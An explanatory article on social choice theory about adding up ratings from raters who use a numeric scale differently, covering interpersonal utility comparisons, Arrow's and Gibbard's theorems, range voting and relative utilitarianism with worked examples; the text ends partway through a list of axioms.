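# Adding up ratings from people who use the scale differently

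## Scores, totals and the difficulty of comparing raters

Groups often judge things by having several people score them on a fixed numeric scale, such as 0 to 10, and then summing or averaging the scores. Judges score dives this way, scientists score papers submitted to conferences, and paid workers score chatbot answers. Here, a rater is anyone who assigns scores (a voter, annotator, reviewer, judge or survey respondent), and an item is anything that receives them. An item's point total is the sum of its scores. When every rater scores every item, totals and averages put the items in the same order, because the average is the total divided by the number of raters.

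Adding ratings makes sense only if a point from one rater means as much as a point from another. But some raters have never given a 9, while others give them freely. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, and some keep every score between 6 and 8. Most of the precise terms for this problem come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' views into one decision. Economists in that field have argued since the 1930s about whether anyone can compare two people's utility, which means how well off a person is or how far they get what they want.

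### What one rater's scores contain

Suppose a rater gives items X, Y and Z the scores 2, 3 and 7. The ordinal information is only the ranking, with Z highest and X lowest. The cardinal information includes the relative sizes of the gaps, so it shows that the gap between Y and Z is four times the gap between X and Y. Scores of 2, 6 and 7 would give the same ordinal information but different cardinal information, because Y would be closer to Z than to X.

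Rescaling means multiplying all of one rater's scores by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, doubling the scores 2, 3 and 7 and adding 1 gives 5, 7 and 15. The order stays the same, and so does the ratio between the gaps, which were 1 and 4 and are now 2 and 8. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit similarly changes the readings without changing the temperatures they measure.

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) uses a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, to give meaning to the gaps between one person's scores through choices between gambles. If the scores 2, 3 and 7 accurately measure how much the rater above wants X, Y and Z, then getting Y for certain should be exactly as attractive as a lottery with an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Z, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. A rater with the scores 2, 6 and 7 would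 refuse that lottery and keep Y. A person's choices can therefore reveal cardinal information, at least if their attitude to risk is orderly enough. But they reveal it only up to rescaling, because a rater whose scores were all doubled would accept and refuse the same lotteries.

### Comparing one rater with another

For example, two raters score two items, X and Y. The first rater gives X a 7 and Y a 4. The second gives X a 2 and Y a 4. X has the higher total, 9 points to 8.

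Add 3 to everything the second rater said, and the totals are 12 and 11. X still wins, since both items gained the same amount. Double the second rater's original scores instead, and the totals are 11 for X and 12 for Y. The winner changes, although the second rater's order and proportions are what they were. A total is therefore indifferent to where each rater puts zero and very sensitive to how large each rater's points are. The property it needs is unit comparability: one point is the same amount for every rater, though their zero points may differ. In the formal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, two sets of scores contain the same information whenever one can get from the first to the second by the rule

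new score of rater *i* = *a* × old score of rater *i* + *b*ᵢ

with one positive number *a* for everybody and a separate constant *b*ᵢ for each rater.

Suppose instead that the group prefers the item with the higher minimum score, to avoid anything that somebody hates. With the original numbers Y wins, since its lowest score is 4 and X's is 2. Add 3 to the second rater's scores and X's minimum rises to 5 while Y's stays at 4, so X wins. This shift didn't change which item had the higher total, but it changes the winner here because the rule compares one rater's 4 with another's 2. The rule therefore requires level comparability, which means that a given score stands for the same degree of merit or satisfaction whoever gives it.

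Level comparability alone does not justify adding scores. If the scores are only ordinal, one can relabel the scale for everyone at once, for instance by replacing every 4 with a 6. This preserves which raters' scores are above which others', and the minimum rule still picks Y, but the totals are now 9 for X and 12 for Y. Harsanyi points out that cardinal scores solve this problem. If two raters mean the same thing by 3 and the same thing by 8, and the differences between each rater's scores are meaningful, then the distance from 3 to 8 gives them a common unit.

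### Arrow's theorem

If comparing raters is so awkward, an obvious alternative is to throw the numbers away and keep the rankings. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, showed in 1950 what that costs. He asked which procedures could turn any collection of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few mild requirements. In the form that has since become standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

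- The procedure must work whatever rankings the raters hand in.
- Its result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every rater puts X above Y, the group must too.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a rater whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference regardless of what the others think.
- The group's order of X and Y must depend only on how the raters order X and Y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

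Arrow proved that with three or more items no procedure satisfies all five. (His 1950 version had two other conditions in place of unanimity: that an item's rise in people's rankings must never count against it, and that no group preference may hold regardless of what people want. He derived unanimity from these together with independence.)

Majority voting fails on the second requirement. Suppose one rater ranks three items X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three raters put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so the group's preferences form a cycle with no best item. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Arrow showed that a cleverer way of combining rankings can avoid this failure only by failing another requirement.

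The Borda count moves the difficulty of comparing raters rather than removing it. With four items, each rater's top choice gets 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1, and the points always produce a ranking. Suppose one rater ranks the items A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Then B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first rater drops B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins with 10. Every rater still has the same preference between A and B, and only B's position relative to C and D in the first rater's order has changed, so the count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also lets a rater help a favorite by dishonestly ranking its rival last.

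The theorem is about rankings. Point totals escape it, on the condition that one point is the same amount for every rater.

### An estimate or a wish

How hard that condition is to meet depends on what a score is a score of.

A 7 for a translation can be an estimate of its accuracy. All the raters are judging that same accuracy, and each number is more or less right. Votes can also be estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice treats jurors' votes as judgements about a fact, whether the defendant did it, that exists independently of the voting procedure. By contrast, when six friends planning a trip rate holiday destinations, a 7 from one of them reports how much that friend wants to go there. The friends are not all measuring one quantity, so a friend who gives the beach a 2 has made no mistake.

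Arrow similarly distinguished an objective social good, which would exist whatever people desired, from a good that is somehow a composite of their desires. His theorem concerns the second. Many real ratings mix the two. A voter's score for a candidate may reflect both a judgment of competence and a preference about whose taxes should go up, and the voter may not know how much each contributes.

Where scores are estimates, differences in the use of the scale are a factual problem. Each rater has some systematic way of turning a judgement of quality into a number, and where it differs from other raters' ways the usual word is miscalibration. One can find it out. Imagine that a rater gives a 5 to an item whose quality is really 2, and an 8 to one whose quality is really 8. If this rater's scores follow a straight line, the rater is halving the quality and adding 4, so that a 7 from the same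 person points to a quality of 6. In practice raters are inconsistent from day to day, and there may be no items whose true quality anyone has established. Two reviewers may never have scored the same paper, in which case a harsh reviewer looks exactly like one who drew a bad batch. These are obstacles to finding an answer that exists. (They assume, of course, that there is a single quality to estimate, which is plausible for the accuracy of a translation and less so for the charm of a poem.)

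When people use scores to report wishes, it is less clear that an answer exists. Saying that one friend's 7 expresses a stronger desire than another's 8 requires comparing two minds, and a long tradition in economics holds that such comparisons have no scientific content.

### Whether anyone can compare two people's wishes

The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known statement of the sceptical view in 1932. He argued that people cannot learn anything about someone else's mind by introspection, and so "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Arrow took the same view and allowed only rankings in his framework, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's.

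The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons made the underlying argument, which List (2002) quotes in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that nobody could ever discover this if the difference were the same in all directions. If all of one rater's wishes were multiplied by a thousand, the rater would still have the same favourite and accept the same lotteries, so no choice would reveal the difference.

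List separates two conclusions that people often draw together from this. The first is that comparisons are underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of how one person's utility relates to another's. The second is that they are indeterminate, meaning that there is also no fact about which account is true. Only the second, stronger claim creates a problem of principle. List grants the sceptics the first, even for an observer who knows every choice a person would make, including choices between lotteries, and has bodily measurements such as heartbeat or neural activity. To infer equal satisfaction from equal heartbeats, the observer must assume that heartbeat and satisfaction are linked in the same way in both people, which the measurements cannot show.

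But he denies that this makes comparison impossible, and draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no observation of a foreign speaker could settle whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". People still translate, using conventions that are not arbitrary. Similarly, one can assume a fixed link between utility and some observable sign, or decide on moral grounds to count certain states equally for everyone. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses one candidate from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Counting these steps gives a common unit if one treats each step as equal across people, though a follower of Jevons can still reject that assumption.

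John Harsanyi, the most prominent defender of full comparison, starts from ordinary life. Someone who wonders which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is already comparing gains between people. Harsanyi's theoretical argument is that people's tastes differ because of causes such as genes, upbringing and experience. If all those causes are listed for each person, a single function, the same for everybody, gives the satisfaction that a person with given characteristics gets from given circumstances. Nobody knows this function well, and guesses about it will often be wrong, particularly across cultures, but they are still meaningful. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may defeat any observer, such as admirers of a very esoteric school of abstract art, who may be enjoying themselves enormously or deceiving themselves. The weak point is the premise that the listed causes explain every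 difference in satisfaction on one common scale. This premise is reasonable, but it is more or less what Jevons questions.

Amartya Sen, whose work did most to bring comparisons between people back into social choice theory, does not require full comparability. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability and none, although many everyday judgements presuppose something in between. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives the example of the emperor Nero. One can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if one cannot match any two Romans' feelings point for point. Sen also worries that even a perfect comparison of people's satisfaction could be a poor guide to who is badly off, because people who live with long deprivation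 often train themselves to want little and to take pleasure in small things.

The sceptics seem right that no observation forces anyone to adopt a common unit, but it does not follow that all units are equally good, and few people behave as if they were. Robbins himself thought less was at stake than the tone of the debate suggested. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, opens by calling the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". The defenders also leave a gap for someone adding up a table of ratings, because being confident that people can be compared somehow is not enough to determine what number to multiply a particular rater's scores by.

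### Three raters and three outputs

A small example, which later sections also use, shows how much can depend on that number. Raters P, Q and R score three outputs, A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total** | **22** | **16** | **19** |

A wins and B comes last. Subtracting 6 from each of Q's and R's scores and multiplying the result by 5 makes their scores run from 0 to 10 too.

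| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q, stretched | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| R, stretched | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **20** | **15** |

B wins and A comes last. The group's ranking has reversed, even though every rater has kept the same order and the same proportions between gaps.

Nobody can tell from the nine original scores which table to trust. Perhaps Q and R see little difference between the three outputs, in which case their scores of 6, 8 and 7 accurately reflect that and P's strong view ought to prevail. Or perhaps they never score anything below 6 or above 8, and an 8 is their highest praise. Majority voting would choose B in either case, because both Q and R prefer it to A and the method ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

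More data would help, but how much depends on what the scores mean. Suppose Q gave other items a 1 and a 10. If the scores estimate quality, this is good evidence that Q uses the whole scale and found these three outputs nearly equal. If the scores express wishes, it shows that Q cares less about this choice than about some others, but we still don't know how strongly Q cares compared with P.

Sen's partial comparability can be applied here with a single number, *k*, where one of Q's or R's points is worth *k* of P's. P prefers A to B by 10 points, and Q and R each prefer B to A by 2, so B beats A when 4*k* is greater than 10, that is, when *k* is above 2.5. (C lies halfway between A and B for all three raters, so it never wins outright.) The first table assumes that *k* is 1 and the second that it is 5. Someone who is sure only that *k* is less than 2 can choose A, and someone sure only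 that it is more than 3 can choose B. Someone sure only that *k* is between 2 and 4 can't tell which of the two wins.

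## Range voting: how totals escape Arrow's theorem, and on what condition

Range voting lets each voter score every candidate within fixed limits and elects the candidate with the highest total. Warren Smith proposed it under that name in 2000, and some writers call it score voting. Teachers had long averaged marks in the same way.

To define the rule exactly, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score that voter *i* gives to candidate *j*. The election rules set a lowest and a highest score, say 0 and 10, and each *s*ᵢⱼ may be any number from one to the other. With *n* voters, the total of candidate *j* is

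*T*ⱼ = *s*₁ⱼ + *s*₂ⱼ + … + *s*ₙⱼ

and a candidate wins if nobody else has a higher total. Listing all the candidates by their totals gives a complete group ranking, which is what Arrow's theorem is about.

Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, points out that many familiar voting methods also add up scores, and differ from range voting mainly in the ballots they forbid. In plurality voting, the scores are 0 and 1, and each voter may give only one candidate a 1. The Borda count has a longer scale, but each voter must use every number on it exactly once. Approval voting also uses 0 and 1, but lets voters give a 1 to as many candidates as they like. Range voting allows the same freedom on a finer scale. Hillinger sees no reason for the restrictions, just as someone sorting sticks by whether they are longer than a metre would have no reason to decide in advance that only one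 of them may be.

### Arrow's conditions, restated for scores

Arrow wrote his conditions for rankings, so they need some translation before anyone can test range voting against them. Sen's method was to let the procedure take in numbers instead of rankings and to rewrite each condition to match. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the general version, and Hillinger has one for ballots. Range voting meets all five conditions:

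- The procedure must work whatever scores the voters hand in. Any set of numbers has a sum, so it does.
- The result must be a ranking and never a cycle. Totals are ordinary numbers, so if X's total is at least Y's and Y's is at least Z's, then X's is at least Z's. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's paradox each give 10 to their favourite, 5 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Majority voting produces a cycle, but each candidate's total is 15, which is a tie.
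- If every voter scores X above Y, the group must rank X above Y. Adding up larger numbers gives a larger total.
- There must be no dictator. A voter who gives X 10 points and Y none will lose if two others do the opposite.
- The group's order of X and Y must depend only on the scores that voters give to those two. Let *g*ᵢ be the gap on voter *i*'s ballot, meaning the score for X minus the score for Y. X's lead over Y is *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ, and no third candidate's score appears in it.

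The Borda count fails this independence condition because a voter can't move C and D above B without changing B's points. Under range voting, a voter who comes to admire C and D raises their scores and leaves B's unchanged.

Independence holds here because each score is a fixed number. Hillinger treats a score like the length of a stick, which does not depend on the other sticks in the pile. But voters may change their scores when a candidate withdraws. Somebody who gives X, Y and Z the scores 10, 8 and 0 might give X 10 and Y 0 if Z withdrew, so Y would lose 8 points. Hillinger accepts that voters in a two-candidate race have a strong incentive to use the whole scale. Strictly speaking, this doesn't break the condition, because the condition concerns how a given set of ballots is counted, and here the ballots themselves have changed. But the outcome of an election can still depend on who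 else is standing.

### The assumption that a score ballot drops

Range voting seems to do what Arrow proved impossible because translating his conditions from rankings to scores changes one of them, independence. Arrow's version lets the group's order of X and Y depend only on how the voters order them, while the restated version lets it depend on how the voters score them.

In the example of raters P, Q and R, A beats B by 22 points to 16. If P had given A 1 point instead of 10, B would have won by 16 to 13. Each rater's order of A and B is the same in both cases, so range voting violates independence as Arrow wrote it.

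Range voting drops an assumption that comes before any of the five conditions, which is that the procedure receives only rankings. Under that assumption, two sets of ballots with the same rankings must lead to the same result.

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, Kelly (1987) records Arrow's account of how he came to make this assumption. The economist Harold Hotelling had taught him at Columbia that utility numbers are only a way of writing down a ranking. In the summer of 1948, Arrow was at the RAND Corporation, where people were applying game theory to relations with the Soviet Union. The philosopher Olaf Helmer asked him how a whole country could have a utility function. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer suggested that he write it up. When he did, he replaced the utility functions with rankings, because he thought the functions expressed nothing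 more than rankings. Within weeks he had the theorem.

Arrow also required the group's choice between two options to depend only on information about those two, which seemed natural to him. He told Kelly that "if I had realized how crucial it was, I might have been more disturbed".

### Why knowing the gaps is not enough

Scores show the gaps between candidates as well as their order, but Sen proved that this alone can't explain how range voting escapes Arrow's theorem. Theorem 8\*2 of his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* concerns procedures that have full cardinal information about every rater but no way of comparing one rater with another. With three or more items, none of these procedures meets Arrow's restated conditions.

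Incomparability here means that the group ranking must stay the same when each rater's scores undergo a separate rescaling:

new score of rater *i* = *a*ᵢ × old score of rater *i* + *b*ᵢ

Each *a*ᵢ is positive. Under unit comparability there was a single *a* for everybody, whereas now each rater may have a different one.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the central step of the proof in a few lines. Take any two items, X and Y. By independence, only the raters' scores for X and Y can affect how the group orders them. Suppose one rater gives X a 7 and Y a 4, and pick any other two numbers in the same order, such as 10 and 1. Multiplying this rater's scores by 3 and subtracting 11 turns the 7 into a 10 and the 4 into a 1. In general, the rescaling that turns scores *x* and *y* into *x*′ and *y*′ is

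*a* = (*x*′ − *y*′) / (*x* − *y*)  and  *b* = *x*′ − *ax*

and *a* is positive because both pairs are in the same order. If the rater scored X and Y equally, a shift is enough.

One can do this separately for every rater, so one can turn any set of scores for X and Y into any other set that keeps each rater's order. The procedure must give the same answer for both sets. It can therefore use only each rater's order, as in Arrow's theorem, so it must have a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert also show that if dictators are allowed, unanimity holds, and small changes in scores have no abrupt effects, the only remaining rules follow one person's scores.

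The proof works because it involves only two items at a time. Rescaling is a straight-line relation between old scores and new ones, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points. With three items this usually fails. For example, no rescaling turns the scores 2, 3 and 7 into 2, 6 and 7. Roberts gives the same reason in terms of gaps between scores. A single rater's cardinal information consists of comparisons between gaps, and it takes at least three items to have two gaps. Independence rules out using the third item, and without it the scores contain no more information than a ranking.

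Normalisation escapes the theorem by giving up independence, because it lets the other items determine how large each rater's points are. Range voting keeps independence, so it must give up incomparability instead.

### What a total needs

How much comparability does it need? After separate rescalings, X's lead over Y is

*a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*g*ₙ

The constants *b*ᵢ cancel because each rater's constant is added to both totals. The multipliers remain and act as voting weights. Multiplying Q's scores by 5 has the same effect on the order of the items as letting Q vote five times. The multipliers factor out of the sum only if they are all equal, in which case they change the size of X's lead but not which item leads. Totals therefore require unit comparability and nothing more.

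Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the converse in 1977. Suppose that units are comparable across raters but levels are not. Roberts reports their result that the only procedures meeting the restated conditions then rank items by a weighted sum of the scores, and that the weights are equal if the procedure must treat all raters alike. Some other consideration may decide between items with exactly the same sum. Economists usually describe the result as a characterisation of utilitarianism, because utilitarians apply the plain sum to people's utilities.

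The case of two raters shows why the sum appears. Suppose X gets 7 from one rater and 2 from the other, while Y gets 4 and 5, for a total of 9 each. Shifting all of one rater's scores by the same amount must not change the ranking, so we can subtract 4 from the first rater's scores and 2 from the second's. Now X has 3 and 0, and Y has 0 and 3. A procedure that treats the raters alike and the items alike must rank X and Y equally, and the same method works for any two items with equal totals. If X's total is higher than Y's, lowering one of X's scores by the difference gives an item that ties with Y. X ranks above that item, and therefore above Y, provided that a higher score from one rater counts in an item's favour when the other scores are unchanged.

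Other assumptions about comparability lead to different rules, so deciding which comparisons are possible largely determines the choice of rule. If only levels are comparable, and a few mild conditions hold, Blackorby and Bossert report that the rule must rank items by the score at one fixed position in each item's sorted list, such as the lowest or the median. If both levels and units are comparable, a somewhat longer list of conditions leaves only sums and a version of the lowest-score rule that breaks ties by the next-lowest score.

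### Axioms for ballots

The argument about shifts concerns utilities and does not carry over easily to ballots. A ballot with the scores 0, 5 and 5 is visibly different from one with 5, 10 and 10, and election officials have no reason to treat them as the same. Roberts uses the term "total comparability" for cases where an independent yardstick fixes every number, so that any rescaling changes the information. With so much information, many rules meet Arrow's restated conditions, including adding up the squares of the scores, so an election needs some further reason to add the scores themselves.

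Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, answers with six axioms for an election with at least three voters. Four of them are these:

- The order of two candidates does not change if the voters swap ballots.
- If no voter scores X below Y and at least one scores X above Y, X ranks higher.
- Small changes in the scores do not make the ranking jump.
- A voter who gives X and Y the same score has no influence on their order, whatever that score is.

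Macé proves that any rule satisfying these four axioms must convert each score into a value, using one increasing function for all voters, and then add the values. Adding the squares of the scores, for example, still qualifies. The remaining two axioms require that tied candidates still tie after all their scores shrink by the same factor, and after every score *s* becomes 10 − *s* (on a scale from 0 to 10), which turns points for a candidate into points against. Range voting is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms.

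Adding the squares of the scores fails the reversal test. A candidate with scores of 6 and 8 ties with one who has 10 and 0, since 36 + 64 = 100. (Any other voters can score the two equally.) After reversal, the scores are 4 and 2 against 0 and 10, and the sums of squares are 20 and 100, so the candidates no longer tie.

The axioms also make every point on the scale worth the same. Let *z* be the score for which a candidate with two *z*'s ties with a candidate who has a 0 and a 10. If all the scores are reversed, two scores of 10 − *z* tie with a 10 and a 0, which is the same pair as before, so *z* equals 10 − *z* and must be 5. Halving every score then shows that two scores of 2.5 tie with a 0 and a 5. Repeating these steps divides the scale as finely as one likes, and the ban on jumps extends the result to the numbers in between.

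*Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) uses different axioms to characterise both range voting and a version in which voters may write any number. The axioms include equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and reinforcement, which requires that if two groups of voters separately reach the same result, they also reach it when they vote together. Pivato also introduces a condition that rules out what he calls minority overrides. Without limits on the scores, one voter could outweigh everyone else by writing a big enough number. Macé notes that Pivato's approach does not distinguish adding the scores from adding some increasing function of them, a distinction that the axioms about ties make.

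None of this mentions utility or requires knowing what voters feel, but the axiom that lets voters swap ballots without changing the result still involves a comparison between them. It makes a three-point gap count the same whoever wrote it. That is a decision about how to treat ballots, and it may or may not match what the voters meant by them.

### Whether a common scale gives a common unit

Hillinger thinks an election needs no comparison between voters beyond treating their ballots equally. In his view, the fixed scale makes different voters' gains and losses comparable, and Arrow reached his impossibility result because he ruled out such comparisons at the start. Robbins had denied that economists advising on policy could compare people's gains scientifically. Hillinger replies that this is irrelevant to an election, where the voters supply the numbers and nobody has to inspect their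 minds.

He adds that people outside politics routinely add up scores. American pollsters ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100, and a German survey uses −5 to +5. No one suggests marking a class of 30 students by rank, from 1 to 30. On stretching the ballots, Macé similarly argues that rescaling utilities may be legitimate when they have no common scale, but that voters already have one.

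The comparison with school marks supports Hillinger's argument less than it appears to, because a teacher giving a mark is estimating how well a student did, whereas a voter's score may only express what the voter wants, which can't be checked against anything.

Critics answer that the rule can stop voters from writing anything above 10, but can't ensure that two voters who write 10 want a candidate equally. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal rejects range voting because he thinks it presupposes comparisons of utility that are neither possible nor acceptable. The philosopher Mathias Risse objects more cautiously that comparisons between people become more problematic as a procedure allows more detailed information.

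Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, quotes both and agrees with part of this. No ballot can show how one person's wishes compare with another's, because a voter chooses only between candidates, never between being one person with A in office and being someone else with B in office. Lehtinen concludes that the numbers on score ballots do not contain comparisons between people, although they appear to.

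But he thinks it is wrong to hold this against range voting, since the same is true of every other voting rule. Anyone who asks whether the winner was a good result for the voters as a whole has to compare people, and can make the same comparison for every rule under study. The economist Clifford Hildreth had argued in 1953 that majority voting compares people too, because it weighs the number who gain against the number who lose. In the example of P, Q and R, a majority vote elects B over A by giving each rater's preference the same weight. That is also an assumption about how much each of them stands to gain, and it could easily be false.

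The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Range voting always produces a consistent ranking, and the order of any two candidates doesn't depend on the scores given to a third. This follows from arithmetic alone. But to conclude that the winner is also the candidate who does the voters the most good in total, we have to assume that a point means the same for every voter.

Hillinger also wants this stronger conclusion. He imagines delegates at a constitutional convention who choose a voting rule only out of self-interest. Each delegate assumes that any ballot in a future election is equally likely to reflect his or her own preferences. A candidate's average score is then the delegate's expected utility if that candidate wins, and range voting elects the candidate who maximizes it. But the argument starts by equating the score on a voter's ballot with the utility that voter will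 experience, so it already assumes the comparability that the critics deny. If one voter writes 10 out of mild approval and another out of desperation, the average of their scores isn't anybody's expected utility.

Arrow eventually accepted the more modest claim. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, an American group that campaigns for approval voting, he agreed that his theorem does not apply to voting rules that use scores, and that scores can carry useful information that rankings leave out (*Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*).

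### Gibbard's theorem and exaggerated scores

Even voters who mean the same thing by a point may not score the options honestly. Risse also objects that voters can manipulate fine-grained scores, and Lehtinen, who is much more favorable to adding up utilities, calls range voting highly manipulable.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every voting rule has this problem. His theorem covers every procedure in which each voter picks one of several permitted actions, such as marking a name, writing a ranking or filling in a score ballot, and the actions together determine a single winner. Suppose that at least three candidates can win and that no single voter can dictate which of them does. Then some voter, with some set of preferences, has no ballot that is best whatever the other voters do. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Gibbard's isn't limited to rankings, so it applies to range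 voting once there is a rule for breaking ties.

Numbers don't help because, against any given set of other ballots, one ballot beats another if it leads to a winner the voter likes more, no matter how much more. If every voter had a ballot that was best whatever the others did, that ballot would therefore depend only on the voter's ranking, and the procedure would in effect turn rankings into winners. Gibbard could then use Arrow's theorem to show that the procedure had a dictator.

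Suppose that P, Q and R are voters and that their original scores are honest. A wins with 22 points, but Q likes B best, then C, then A. If Q uses only the ends of the scale, giving B 10 points and the others none, B wins with 18 points against 16 for A and 12 for C, and Q gets their favorite instead of their least favorite.

Choosing a score for C is harder because the best one depends on how the others vote, so Q has no ballot that is right in every case. If Q had given C 10 points as well, C would have won with 22. But if R's scores for A, B and C had been 4, 2 and 0, B could not have won whatever Q did. A would have won with 14 if Q had given points to B alone, and C would have won with 15 if Q had given 10 to both B and C.

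With only two candidates, a voter who prefers one of them does best to give that candidate 10 and the other 0. Macé observes that if everyone does this, the outcome is the same as under approval voting. He also cites a 2014 result by Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier for elections with more candidates. They found that in a large electorate of strategic voters, a ballot with several scores leads to the same equilibrium outcomes as approval voting, so intermediate scores make no difference.

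Range voting has an advantage here over older methods, as Hillinger points out. A plurality voter who abandons a hopeless favourite has to give that favourite 0, the same as the most hated candidate. A range voter can raise a second choice to 10 and leave the favourite at 10 too, which hides the preference between them but doesn't reverse it.

Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is usually beneficial. Under the common voting rules he modeled, strategic voters elected the candidate with the highest total utility more often than honest voters did, because candidates with broad support attracted more strategic votes. This is less reassuring for range voting, where honest ballots already let voters show how strongly they feel.

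Not everyone exaggerates. Macé describes an experiment with score ballots during the 2012 French presidential election, in which many voters used scores from the middle of the scale, and he suggests that people often vote to express an opinion rather than to affect the result. But adding up scores gives voters who exaggerate more influence than honest ones. If two voters have the same mild preference, and one honestly writes 6 and 5 while the other writes 10 and 0, the second has ten times the influence. Using the median score instead of the total limits how much a voter can gain by exaggerating.

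## Relative utilitarianism: stretching every rater to the same range

Range voting leaves it to voters how much of the scale to use, and those who use more of it have more influence. Relative utilitarianism takes that decision away from them. It sets each rater's worst item to 0 and best item to 1, places the others in proportion between the two, and then adds. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the score that rater *i* gave to item *x*, the stretched score is

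*s*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest scores that rater *i* gave to anything. A rater who scored everything alike has no range to stretch, and counts as giving 0 to every item.

The subtraction removes each rater's zero point and the division removes the size of each rater's points, so doubling Q's scores or adding 3 to them doesn't change the result. (Standardising scores by their mean and spread has the same property.) Because of Sen's theorem, relative utilitarianism can't also satisfy independence.

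### Adding a fourth output

Stretching the ratings from P, Q and R gives A a total of 1 point, B 2 and C 1.5, so B wins. Now suppose we add a fourth output, D, which P rates 5 and Q and R both rate 0. All three raters keep their original ratings for A, B and C.

P's scores still run from 0 to 10, but Q's and R's lowest score drops from 6 to 0. Their range therefore grows from 2 points to 8, and their 6 for A becomes 6/8 instead of 0.

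| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| R | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **2** | **2.25** | **0.5** |

Now A wins, and B has also fallen behind C, even though D came last. Plain totals would have ranked them A, C, B with or without D.

Adding D reduces the value of one of Q's points from 10/2 = 5 of P's points to 10/8 = 1.25. This value is the exchange rate *k* from the earlier example, and B beats A only if *k* is above 2.5. D therefore changes the winner if Q and R both score it below 4, whatever score on the scale P gives it. This gives power to whoever draws up the list, because a supporter of A who can't change any votes can still help A by adding an option that B's supporters detest.

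The change may not be a mistake, though. Before Q and R rated D, nobody could tell whether a 2-point gap was large or small for them. Their zeros for D suggest it was small.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) make this case in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* with an example from the economist David Pearce. Five children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four out of five prefer the first option. If these two are the only items, stretching turns every child's preference into one full point, and the first option wins by 4 to 1, as it would in a majority vote. But if the children also score outcomes that nobody is proposing, in which one of the other four dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing by comparison and the second option wins. Arrow's independence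 condition forbids using these further outcomes to choose between the two options.

Peitler and Schlag separate two versions of the rule. The first stretches each rater's scores over the items on offer, so adding D can reverse the order of A and B. The second stretches them over a fixed set of every item that could conceivably be offered. D is already in that set, so offering it doesn't change anyone's stretched scores. But the order of A and B now depends on what Q and R think of D even when nobody can choose it. If they had given D a 5 instead of a 0, B would have beaten A by 2 points to about 1.67. Arrow's framework excludes both kinds of dependence, the first only implicitly. The second version seems better protected against nominations meant to manipulate the result, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are conceivable, and including a sufficiently terrible one would make almost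 any disagreement about the others look trivial.

### The axioms of Dhillon and Mertens

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions lead to this rule and no other. Their raters rank lotteries over the items as well as the items themselves, and both the raters' rankings and the group's must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for orderly choice under risk. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe the other requirements:

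- A very weak form of monotonicity ties the group's preferences to the raters'.
- Anonymity means that the raters can swap preferences without changing the result.
- Continuity rules out certain abrupt changes in the group's ranking. Its exact form is intricate, because no rule can satisfy the simplest version together with anonymity and respect for unanimous preferences. Without it, the other axioms would allow a rater's weight to depend on how many others had the same preferences.
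- Independence of redundant alternatives replaces Arrow's independence.

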